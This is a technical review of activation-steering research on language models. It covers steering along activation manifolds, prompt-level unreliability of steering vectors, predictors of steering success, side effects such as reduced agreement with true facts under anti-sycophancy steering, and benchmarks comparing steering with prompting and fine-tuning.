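Wurgaft and colleagues also ran the experiment in reverse. They chose 20 points along a path on the behaviour manifold, such as the path from Thursday to Sunday, and searched for activations that would make the model produce those outputs. The search started from activations along a straight line.

The paths it found bent towards the activation manifold, even though many activations can lead to the same output and a quite different path was possible. On a measure of fit where 1 is perfect, they scored 0.77 for weekdays, 0.75 for months, 0.78 for letters and 0.47 for ages. Straight lines scored between 0.23 and 0.42. *Steering Along Manifolds to Control Neural Networks*, a post from Goodfire, the company behind the study, points out that the two shapes didn't have to match, because a path through activation space could have produced messy, unrelated changes in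 the output.

The match is less complete than these scores suggest, because they count only deviations in directions along which the activation manifold itself extends. A path could stray in other directions without affecting its score. Even on this measure, the fit for ages was moderate.

### A car on a hill

The same study trained a small network to predict the next frame of Mountain Car, a simulation in which a car must build up momentum to escape a valley. The car's position is a single number, but the activations for successive positions form a curve that folds back on itself, so the network's activations are similar when the car is at the left-hand wall and when it is near the goal on the right.

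When the experimenters moved the activation along the curve in 20 steps, the car in the predicted frames moved smoothly up the hill. When they moved it along the straight line, the car blurred or its position became unclear, and then it jumped to its destination. Goodfire's *The World Inside Neural Networks* explains that some straight paths cross regions of activation space that the network can't handle, while others pass through the activation for a different position, so the car appears there instead.

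For the car, distances along the activation curve had a correlation of 0.996 with distances between outputs, compared with 0.06 for straight-line distances. This is the largest contrast in the study, but it's weaker evidence than it looks because the output distances also came from activations. The experimenters calculated the probability of each position from how close an activation was to the average activation for that position, whereas the weekday outputs were the model's own answers. The predicted frames are better evidence because the network produced them itself.

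### Steering a mean without changing the spread

A straight path can also move the intended quantity through its values in order while disturbing another quantity. In *The Shape of Beliefs*, Sarfati, Bigelow and colleagues (2026) gave Llama 3.2 1B long lists of numbers drawn from a normal distribution. After about 100 numbers, the model's probabilities for the next number roughly matched that distribution, which they describe as a belief about its mean and standard deviation. When they varied the mean from 300 to 700 and kept the standard deviation at 100, the activations lay along a curve, which they call a belief manifold.

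They then steered the model from a mean of 300 towards 700. By the time the mean reached 500, the spread had grown well beyond 100 on the straight path but had stayed close to 100 on the curved path. The mean alone would not have revealed this difference. For example, an even mixture of the bell curves centred on 300 and 700 has a mean of 500, but its standard deviation is 224.

Moving along the straight line here shifted the output without the disorder seen for weekdays, but it also changed something other than the intended value.

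Wide outputs also occur without any intervention. When the numbers in the prompt switched from a mean of 300 to a mean of 700, the mean of the model's outputs adjusted quickly, but their spread widened and took about 300 tokens to recover. The wide outputs are unnatural only compared with outputs for lists with a constant mean. Whether an activation counts as off-manifold therefore depends on which natural activations a researcher uses to fit the manifold.

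A researcher who independently repeated the experiment in the same model found the same difference between the two paths, but couldn't reproduce another result. Sarfati and colleagues had trained probes to recognise particular means, and reported that they could estimate the probe for a mean of 350 from those for 300 and 400. A systematic representation should allow this kind of prediction about an untried value. In the repeat, the estimated probes resembled the trained ones much less closely than reported, even when the researcher ran the original code. Steering with the probes kept the spread steady only between means of about 300 and 500.

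### How order depends on the path

In the weekday experiment, both paths changed the same layer's output and connected the same pairs of days. A researcher who tried only straight lines might have concluded that the layer has a specific but disorderly effect on the answer, while one who tried only the curve would have called the effect systematic. Both would have described their own results correctly, because position along a line and position along the curve are different variables.

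Whether a component's effects are systematic therefore depends on how the researcher moved it as well as on the component itself. It also depends on the prompt. Shafran and Geva (2026) found in *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment* that a direction that promotes a concept in one context can suppress it in another.

A curved path from Monday to Thursday reaches activations that the straight line does not. If no point on the line makes the model answer "Tuesday", renumbering the points won't help, but taking a different path might.

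But being able to choose the path creates a similar problem, because finding some orderly path shows very little. We could draw a curve through the seven averages in alphabetical order, from Friday to Wednesday, and the answers would probably follow that order, at least at the averages themselves.

The calendar path is special because neighbouring days have similar activations. On the circle of radius 1, straight segments joining the days in calendar order have a total length of 6.1, compared with 10.3 in alphabetical order. A researcher can find the shorter path from the natural activations, before running any intervention. Orderly outputs along a path chosen this way are much better evidence than orderly outputs along a path chosen because it produced them.

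### Labels and known orders

The curves in the weekday study depended on answer labels, which determined which activations went into each average. These labels came from the questions, not from the results of the interventions, so using them didn't guarantee that the steering would succeed.

Wurgaft and colleagues supplied the order of the averages for letters and ages. For weekdays and months, they found that the averages formed a loop in the two directions of greatest variation. They used each average's angle around this loop as its position along the activation curve, so the order for these tasks came from the model's activations rather than a calendar.

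A bigger concern is that the curve passes exactly through every average. Tuesday's average activation should usually make the model answer "Tuesday", so a path through the averages for Monday, Tuesday and Wednesday will tend to produce those answers in that order. The outputs between the averages are a better test of the curve, and they may change abruptly, as *Spokes, not a Ring* found in an earlier layer. A stricter test would leave some averages out. For example, a researcher could fit the curve to every fifth one of the study's 91 ages and check whether the points in between produce the missing ages.

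*Riemannian-Manifold Steering* tests a path found without using the correct answer to any question. The experimenters supplied a list of possible answers, but not their order. They trained a small network to convert activations into points, so that the distances between points matched the distances between the model's outputs. They then looked for the shortest path between two values according to those distances. The table gives the share of in-between values that each kind of path visited.

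| Task | Curve fitted with labels | Path learned without labels |
|---|---|---|
| Weekdays | 37% | 63% |
| Months | 82% | 50% |
| Letters | 59% | 28% |
| Ages | 95% | 14% |

On weekdays, the learned path did better than the labelled curve, so labels aren't always necessary. But on the longer lists, the learned path skipped most of the values in between. The comparison isn't quite fair, because the learned path replaced the whole activation and the labelled curve replaced only part of it. The learned path also reached its destination more often. On weekdays, the target day was the most likely token at the end of 76% of the learned paths, compared with 29% of the labelled ones.

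Another objection is that weekdays, letters and ages are easy cases, because the model has seen them in order many times during training. To test an unfamiliar order, Wurgaft and colleagues assigned unrelated words, such as "film" and "rain", to the squares of a 5 × 5 grid. The model learned which words were neighbours from a sequence of 2,048 words, produced by moving at random between neighbouring squares.

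They then fitted a surface to the activations. Moving vertically on this surface mostly changed the row of the predicted words, and moving horizontally mostly changed the column. Straight paths again jumped between squares. This shows that the order doesn't have to come from training, although the experimenters still used their knowledge of the grid to fit the surface.

### Behaviours without a known order

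Most of the behaviours people want to control are harder to put in order than weekdays. Wurgaft and colleagues mention refusal, sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and persuasion as cases still to test. They measured only the next token, but these behaviours may take a whole reply to appear.

Some of these behaviours do have an order. For example, raters could sort replies from least to most sycophantic. It's harder to know which activations a path between those two extremes should pass through.

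Xu, Xu and Wu (2026), in *PersonaManifold*, built paths without arranging the activations in advance. They had three language models answer questions as about 2,000 different characters, such as a pediatrician who avoids conflict, and averaged the activations for each character. They linked each average to its nearest neighbours, looked for the shortest chain of links between two characters, and smoothed it into a curve. To check the order of the outputs, they gave the steered models a personality questionnaire at ten points along each path. Its scores on five traits, including extraversion, gave an order that didn't depend on the path.

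In the Llama model, trait scores moved towards the target on 69% of steps along the curved path and 52% along the straight line, for the pairs of characters whose two paths differed most. The other two models showed similar gaps. Where the surface was nearly flat, the two paths performed about equally well, as they should if curvature causes the difference. *Curveball Steering* (2026) also reports that its curved method works best when curvature is high.

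This is the best evidence here that curved paths can help without a known order, but control over the traits is crude. Random steps would move a trait in the right direction about half the time, so the straight line hardly beat chance on those pairs. Even on the curve, almost a third of the steps failed to move a trait towards its target.

*Stories in Space* (2026) extends the approach to less numerical concepts by treating a model's beliefs about a story as positions in a space of six emotions, including fear and surprise. But Goodfire's *Can SAEs Capture Neural Geometry* calls finding manifolds without supervision "only half the battle", because researchers would still need to know how the network computes with them.

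Some behaviours, such as the language of a reply, may have no intermediate values. For weekdays, a list of seven average activations gives nearly as much control as the curve. The curve is more useful for quantities such as a car's position, where someone may want a value that isn't on any list.

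## Applying the same intervention across many prompts and behaviours

A steering vector can shift a model's answer smoothly on one prompt and in the wrong direction on another. People who use the vector will apply it to untested prompts, so its effect must also be stable across prompts. To test this, researchers apply one vector at the same strengths to hundreds of prompts and look at the individual results as well as the average.

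### What an average can hide

The usual measure of success comes from Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024), in *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*. They asked models questions with two possible answers, only one of which showed a given behaviour, and measured the logit difference in favour of that answer. They did this at seven steering strengths from −1.5 to 1.5, averaged the logit differences over all the prompts at each strength, and fitted a straight line:

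m̄(α) ≈ c + Sα

Here m̄(α) is the average logit difference at strength α, c is a constant, and the slope S is the steerability score. On average, steering promotes the behaviour if S is positive and suppresses it if S is negative.

Suppose we steer ten prompts. On six of them, the logit difference rises by 2 per unit of steering strength, and on the other four it falls by 1.

| Steering strength | Logit difference on each of the six | Logit difference on each of the four | Average of all ten |
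|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | −3 | 2 | −1.0 |
| 0 | −1 | 1 | −0.2 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.6 |

Steering pushes four of the ten prompts the wrong way, even though the average dose–response curve is exactly a straight line with a slope of 0.8. On those four prompts, the model already preferred the desired answer without steering, and steering at a strength of 1 removes that preference.

Unlike the shuffled dial, steering in this example has a perfectly orderly effect on every prompt, but the same change in strength increases the behaviour on some prompts and decreases it on others. Someone working with one prompt at a time can reverse the direction of steering when needed, but a developer who has to choose one strength for all users can't.

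Researchers report the share of inputs for which steering lowers the logit difference. Tan and colleagues call these inputs anti-steerable. A drop of 0.01 and a drop of 3 count equally toward this share, and neither necessarily changes the model's answer. The share is most useful when reported with the size of the average effect.

### How often steering backfires

Tan and colleagues steered Llama-2-7b-Chat and Qwen-1.5-14b-Chat on 40 datasets, most of them about a single behaviour, such as preferring a small reward now to a larger one later. To get each vector, they recorded activations with the desired answer filled in and with the other answer filled in, then averaged the differences. For every behaviour, the effect of increasing the steering strength varied widely between prompts and was negative for some. In several datasets, steering moved the model away from the desired answer on almost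 half of the prompts.

How the answers were labelled explained much of the variation in some datasets and little in others. Some behaviours were easier to steer when the desired answer was "A", and others when it was "B". The experimenters had already balanced the data by randomising which letter marked the desired answer, so balancing can't fix this.

Tan and colleagues also tested prompts with added instructions that encouraged or discouraged the behaviour. Vectors that worked on the original prompts generally still worked on the new ones, though less well on average, especially in Qwen. They carried over best when the unsteered model behaved similarly on both kinds of prompt. This is a problem for practical use, because people mostly want to steer a model towards behaviour it doesn't already show.

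In *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, Joschka Braun investigated why these failures occur. Using Llama 2-7B-Chat and 36 of the multiple-choice datasets, he made each vector from 250 examples and tested it at a strength of 1 on 500 new prompts. He also tried seven ways of writing the training examples, some with instructions or demonstrations of the behaviour.

All seven versions raised the average logit difference, and none was clearly best. Depending on the version, steering lowered the logit difference on 29% to 43% of prompts. This share varied more between behaviours, from 3% to 50%. For the six most steerable behaviours, the average logit difference rose by 2.12 to 3.15. For the six least steerable, steering lowered the logit difference on about half of the prompts, and some versions lowered the average.

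The seven versions often gave quite different vectors, with cosine similarities ranging from 0.07 to 0.86 (1 means two vectors point the same way, and 0 means they are at right angles). Yet a behaviour that was easy to steer with one version was usually easy to steer with the others. Agreement was much weaker for individual prompts, and negative for some pairs of versions. Rewriting the training examples therefore changes which prompts backfire more than it changes how many do.

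### Geometric warning signs

Braun found two properties of the training activations that predicted which behaviours would steer badly. One is how closely the examples align in direction. Each example gives a difference between two activations, and the steering vector is the average of these differences. Suppose two examples give (3, 4) and (3, −4). Both differences have length 5, but their average, (3, 0), has length 3 because the second entries cancel. The average has a cosine similarity of 0.6 with each difference, so it only partly matches the direction of either.

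More cancellation makes the vector shorter relative to the differences that went into it. On average, the individual differences were about twice as long as the vector for the most steerable behaviours and more than four times as long for the least steerable. The spread of these lengths, relative to their average, was similar for all the behaviours, so the main problem seems to be variation in the direction of the differences, not in their length.

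The other property is how well the vector's direction separates positive from negative examples. Braun projected all the activations onto this direction and calculated

d′ = |μ₊ − μ₋| / √((σ₊² + σ₋²) / 2)

where μ₊ and μ₋ are the averages for the positive and negative examples and σ₊ and σ₋ are their standard deviations. If the averages are 2 apart and both standard deviations are 0.5, then d′ is 4. With bell-shaped distributions, a cutoff halfway between the averages would misclassify about 2% of the activations. If the standard deviations are 2, then d′ is 1 and the same cutoff misclassifies 31%.

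Across the 36 datasets, behaviours with better agreement and a higher d′ had larger effects and fewer reversals. Braun concludes that a single fixed vector is too simple for many behaviours. He also found that other linear classifiers could separate the examples almost completely, even for behaviours that the vectors steered badly. This is weak evidence that a better direction exists, because he fitted the classifiers to 1,000 activations with 4,096 entries each, and a linear classifier can separate almost any two groups when the entries outnumber the activations.

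The study tests one model on multiple-choice questions, and its evidence is correlational. In *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, a shorter paper on the same experiments, Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025) expect similar results for other methods that add a fixed vector, but they are less sure about methods that transform activations more flexibly.

### Fifty behaviours

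In *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts*, Bas and Novak (2025) tested whether well-separated examples make good steering vectors, which would let developers check a vector before using it. They tested 50 behaviours in Llama 3.1 8B, ranging from writing in capital letters to imitating Marie Curie. GPT-4.1 rated the steered replies from 0 to 100 for how strongly they showed the intended behaviour.

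The separation between positive and negative examples had a correlation of −0.045 with the average rating, so it explained about 0.2% of the variation in steering quality (R² = 0.002). Using more examples reduced the separation but improved steering, which also suggests that a large separation isn't worth seeking for its own sake.

This result has two problems. The paper describes separation in one place as a difference between activations and in another as a difference between trait scores, so it's unclear which one failed to predict success. The ratings also measure how strongly a reply shows a trait, not how much steering changed it, so a trait that the model shows without steering could get a high rating even if the vector did nothing.

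The type of behaviour seemed to matter more. The table compares steering with simply telling the same model whom or what to imitate.

| Type of behaviour | Steering | Prompting |
|---|---|---|
| Personality traits, such as extraversion | 90.8 | 87.9 |
| Misaligned behaviours, such as deception | 71.3 | 69.4 |
| Stock characters, such as pirates | 67.1 | 88.7 |
| Public figures, such as Marie Curie | 51.4 | 89.1 |

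Bas and Novak suggest that steering can strengthen a disposition but can't supply knowledge. This is plausible for public figures, since one fixed vector is unlikely to contain the details of Marie Curie's life. The ranking of the other types is less certain, because stock characters reached higher peak ratings than personality traits when they varied the steering strength.

Steering also made the replies much less relevant and coherent. The average rating for relevance to the question was 44.0, compared with about 80 for prompting, and coherence fell from about 88 to 49.3. Some of the replies that showed a trait strongly probably strayed from the question.

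### Predicting success from the output

Billa (2026), in *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed*, had much more success with a different predictor. He used the logit lens, which applies the model's final matrix to an intermediate activation. A layer's score is the share of prompts for which the resulting top token is the correct answer. If the lens gives "France" for "Paris is the capital of", and is right on 28 of 100 such prompts, the layer scores 0.28.

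Billa tested the measure on 24 families of short completion tasks, each with two possible answers. For each family, he subtracted the average activation for one answer from the average for the target answer. He then added the difference to the model's activations on prompts that called for the non-target answer and recorded how much the target's probability rose. The correlation between a family's highest score at any layer and its largest rise was between 0.86 and 0.91 in all five models. Questions about continents, for example, had a highest score of 0.70 in one comparison, and steering raised the target's probability by 0.77 in Llama-8B. Families about odd and even numbers mostly scored below 0.05, and steering typically raised the probability by less than 0.01.

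The explanation is fairly simple. Let C(h) be the scores that the final matrix gives to an activation h. If C is roughly linear, adding a steering vector d gives

C(h + d) ≈ C(h) + C(d)

so the target becomes more likely if C(d) gives it a higher score than its competitors. A vector can separate two sets of examples perfectly and still fail, if C(d) favours unrelated tokens. In Gemma-2-2B, a trained probe could classify the examples with over 93% accuracy at every layer, but steering at the early layers had no effect.

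The correlations somewhat overstate how well the measure works. Families that score near zero can hardly be steered, and including many of them raises the correlation. Among families that scored above 0.1, the correlation was only about 0.5 in two models, though it stayed between 0.84 and 0.93 in three others. When Billa compared tasks with different formats and numbers of answers, it was just 0.18. The measure also missed some failures. A gender task scored 0.50, but steering raised the probability of "she" by only about 0.01. Billa thinks the probability had little room to rise because it was already about 0.4, but this isn't very convincing, since it could have risen by another 0.6.

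### Why the predictors disagree

Separation between two sets of examples, like a probe's accuracy, doesn't show that later layers use the difference. Billa's measure comes much closer to testing that, because it checks whether the final matrix can already turn the information into the right answer.

Raw separation also doesn't account for spread. Suppose the averages for one behaviour are 4 apart with a standard deviation of 4, and those for another are 2 apart with a standard deviation of 0.5. The first behaviour has twice the separation, but its d′ is 1 and the second's is 4. Bas and Novak's result is therefore compatible with Braun's finding that d′ predicts success.

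The two studies also predicted different outcomes. Bas and Novak rated whole replies, while Billa measured the probability of one token, using nearly the same calculation as his predictor. That similarity makes the outcome easier to predict. Billa's predictor is still useful because anyone can calculate it before steering, but it needs a target token, and behaviours such as sycophancy don't have one. A fair comparison would test both predictors on the same behaviours.

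Sankaranarayanan, Zur and colleagues (2026), in *Surgical Activation Steering via Generative Causal Mediation*, extend this focus on the output to longer replies. To find attention heads that control whether a model writes in verse, they ran a prompt that asked for prose and patched in one head's activation from a prompt that asked for verse. They measured how much this raised the probability of a whole reply in verse relative to one in prose. They then steered the heads with the largest effects and compared the results with those from steering heads chosen using probes.

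Heads chosen by their effects usually worked better than heads chosen using probes. With ordinary steering vectors in Qwen-14B, the success rate at making the model refuse requests, averaged over many settings, was 0.46 for effect-chosen heads, 0.20 for probe-chosen heads and 0.25 for random ones. But with another steering method in the same model, probe-chosen heads did better at producing verse, by 0.45 to 0.20.

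### Steering against sycophancy

A vector that reliably changes the intended behaviour may also change others. *Dual-Stance Evaluation of Sycophancy* (Buchan, 2026) tested whether a vector that makes a model less sycophantic also makes it less likely to agree with true statements. Buchan told Llama-3-8B-Instruct to act as a friend in a casual conversation, then stated opinions from both sides of 25 topics, such as "the Earth is flat" and "the Earth is round", and asked whether it agreed with each. The vector was the average activation before the model disagreed minus the average before it agreed.

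On seven topics, the model mostly agreed with whichever side the user took. For example, it accepted both "cats are better than dogs" and the reverse. It agreed with these statements 93% of the time, and steering at a strength of 2 reduced this by 89%. Steering also reduced agreement with correct statements about settled facts by 20%. When Buchan compared statements that the model had accepted about equally often before steering, the reduction for facts was 14%.

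The vector therefore does more than reduce sycophancy, but it doesn't make the model say no to everything. A test that used only false statements would not have revealed the problem, because the model agreed with fewer than 6% of those before steering, so its agreement could hardly fall further.

The side effect was much larger with a different prompt. When Buchan removed the instruction to act as a friend, the model agreed with the opinions from the sycophantic topics only 5% of the time, so there was almost no sycophancy to correct. But steering at a strength of 1 lowered its agreement with true statements from 100% to 70%, compared with a drop of only 3% at the same strength with the casual prompt.

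Some of this variation was predictable. For each topic, Buchan took the lower of the model's two agreement rates before steering. This rate correlated at 0.88 with the size of the steering effect. A rule fitted to the original topics also predicted the effects on 12 new topics, with a correlation of 0.84 between predicted and actual effects. An effect that varies by topic can still be systematic if researchers can measure in advance what it depends on.

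The test included only six topics about settled facts, and the main results come from one model. In Mistral-7B-Instruct, the same method lowered sycophantic agreement only from 96% to 85%, too little for a useful test of side effects.

### Side effects on many behaviours

In *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*, Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026) measured side effects much more broadly. They made vectors for 67 behaviours in each of three models, and dropped the 15 to 20 vectors per model that didn't reliably change the behaviour they were made for. They applied each remaining vector at five strengths to 96 prompts, which ranged from coding problems to angry complaints. Another language model rated every reply from 1 to 4 on all 67 behaviours. Ong and colleagues then calculated how fast each rating rose or fell as steering strength increased.

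Between 33% and 50% of the pairs showed a significant side effect, so steering one behaviour changed about 22 to 33 others. Significant changes were typically 0.20 to 0.25 points over the usable range of steering strengths. Random vectors changed the ratings by about 0.007 points, so disturbing the model in general doesn't explain these changes.

The side effects were also orderly, and the responses were nearly linear. A single pattern accounted for about 64% of the variation in the effects. Many vectors made replies either more elaborate or more terse, which changed several ratings at once. A vector can evidently affect dozens of behaviours systematically, which makes it a poor tool for controlling any one of them.

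The similarity between two steering vectors can't in general predict their side effects, because it is the same in both directions, while steering towards one behaviour often affects the other differently than the reverse. In Gemma-3-4B, steering towards thoroughness made the model disclose more uncertainty, but steering towards disclosing uncertainty made it less thorough. Among pairs with significant effects both ways, 18% to 26% had effects with opposite signs. The best similarity measure explained at most 23% of the variation in side effects.

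Ong and colleagues did better by estimating, from unsteered text alone, how a change at one layer would alter activations a few layers later. They then used probes to identify which behaviours the altered activations favoured. For side effects the method flagged as large, it correctly predicted 68% to 78% of the time whether the behaviour would increase or decrease. Guessing would be right about half the time if both directions were equally common, so the method could help developers decide what to test but couldn't replace the tests.

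Steering can also disturb prompts unrelated to the target. Billa measured how much his vectors changed predictions on 50 such prompts, then divided the gain in the target's probability by that change. For arithmetic in Gemma-2-2B, the ratio was 0.84 at the layer his predictor recommended, about nine times the 0.094 at the middle layer, where people often steer.

### Steering, prompting and fine-tuning

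Steering is worth using despite these drawbacks only if simpler methods don't work as well. *AXBENCH* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared steering with prompting and with fine-tuning, which trains the model further on examples. The comparison used 500 concepts and two Gemma-2 models, with 2 and 9 billion parameters. The task was to include a concept, such as the Golden Gate Bridge, in replies to ordinary instructions.

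A language model gave each reply 0, 1 or 2 points for expressing the concept, for following the instruction and for fluency. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three:

score = 3 / (1/concept + 1/instruction + 1/fluency)

A reply with 1, 2 and 2 points gets an overall score of 1.5. If any of the three is zero, the overall score is zero, so a vector can't score well by making the model repeat "Golden Gate Bridge" endlessly. For each concept, Wu and colleagues chose the best steering strength on half of the instructions and tested it on the other half. They also measured how well most methods could detect a concept in text, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance.

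| Method | Detection | Steering score (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| Fine-tuning, three methods | not tested | 0.615 to 0.741 |
| ReFT-r1, a direction trained to detect and steer | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference between average activations | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Sparse autoencoder feature | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| Direction from a linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |

Prompting steered best by a wide margin. The probe was among the best methods at detecting concepts but among the worst at steering. Sparse autoencoders scored low partly because their labels often describe particular words instead of broader ideas.

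Other studies are more favourable to steering. Wehner, Abdelnabi and colleagues (2025), in *Taxonomy, Opportunities, and Challenges of Representation Engineering for Large Language Models*, reviewed more than 130 papers and found that methods which alter a model's internal representations tended to control behaviour better than prompting or fine-tuning. But they call for benchmarks that allow thorough comparisons, because the papers use different tasks and baselines. The result from Wu and colleagues deserves more weight for the concepts it covers, because they tested all the methods under the same conditions and their own method, ReFT-r1, lost to prompting.

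Steering methods have improved since then, and some now beat prompting on older benchmarks. In *Does Steering Break Your Model?*, Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tested 23 methods, including prompting and fine-tuning, on the same two Gemma-2 models. They measured side effects on abilities and behaviours including fluency, knowledge, mathematics, social bias, truthfulness and resistance to harmful requests. Any steering method that made the models express the concepts more strongly than prompting did also caused more side effects overall. Methods that learn their intervention through training generally offered a better trade-off than those that just compare average activations.

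Yang and colleagues also tested interventions developed in English on prompts in Chinese, Korean, Italian and Spanish. The concepts often appeared as strongly as in English, but the replies became less relevant and less fluent. Checking only whether the concept appeared would therefore have made the interventions seem more stable than they were.

Steering has one advantage that these scores don't measure, which is that people can adjust its strength in small numerical steps. A prompt has no comparable setting, so steering may give finer control over how strongly a behaviour appears, even if prompting is better at producing the behaviour.

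All the steering results in this comparison come from fairly small models of at most 14 billion parameters. Billa cites a 2026 study of a larger, deployed model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, in which Sofroniew and colleagues at Anthropic found directions for 171 emotion concepts and showed that these directions had causal effects on the model's behaviour. Steering could have such effects and still often produce the opposite of the intended change, as it does in the smaller models, so a test of stability would also need to count the prompts on which it backfired.
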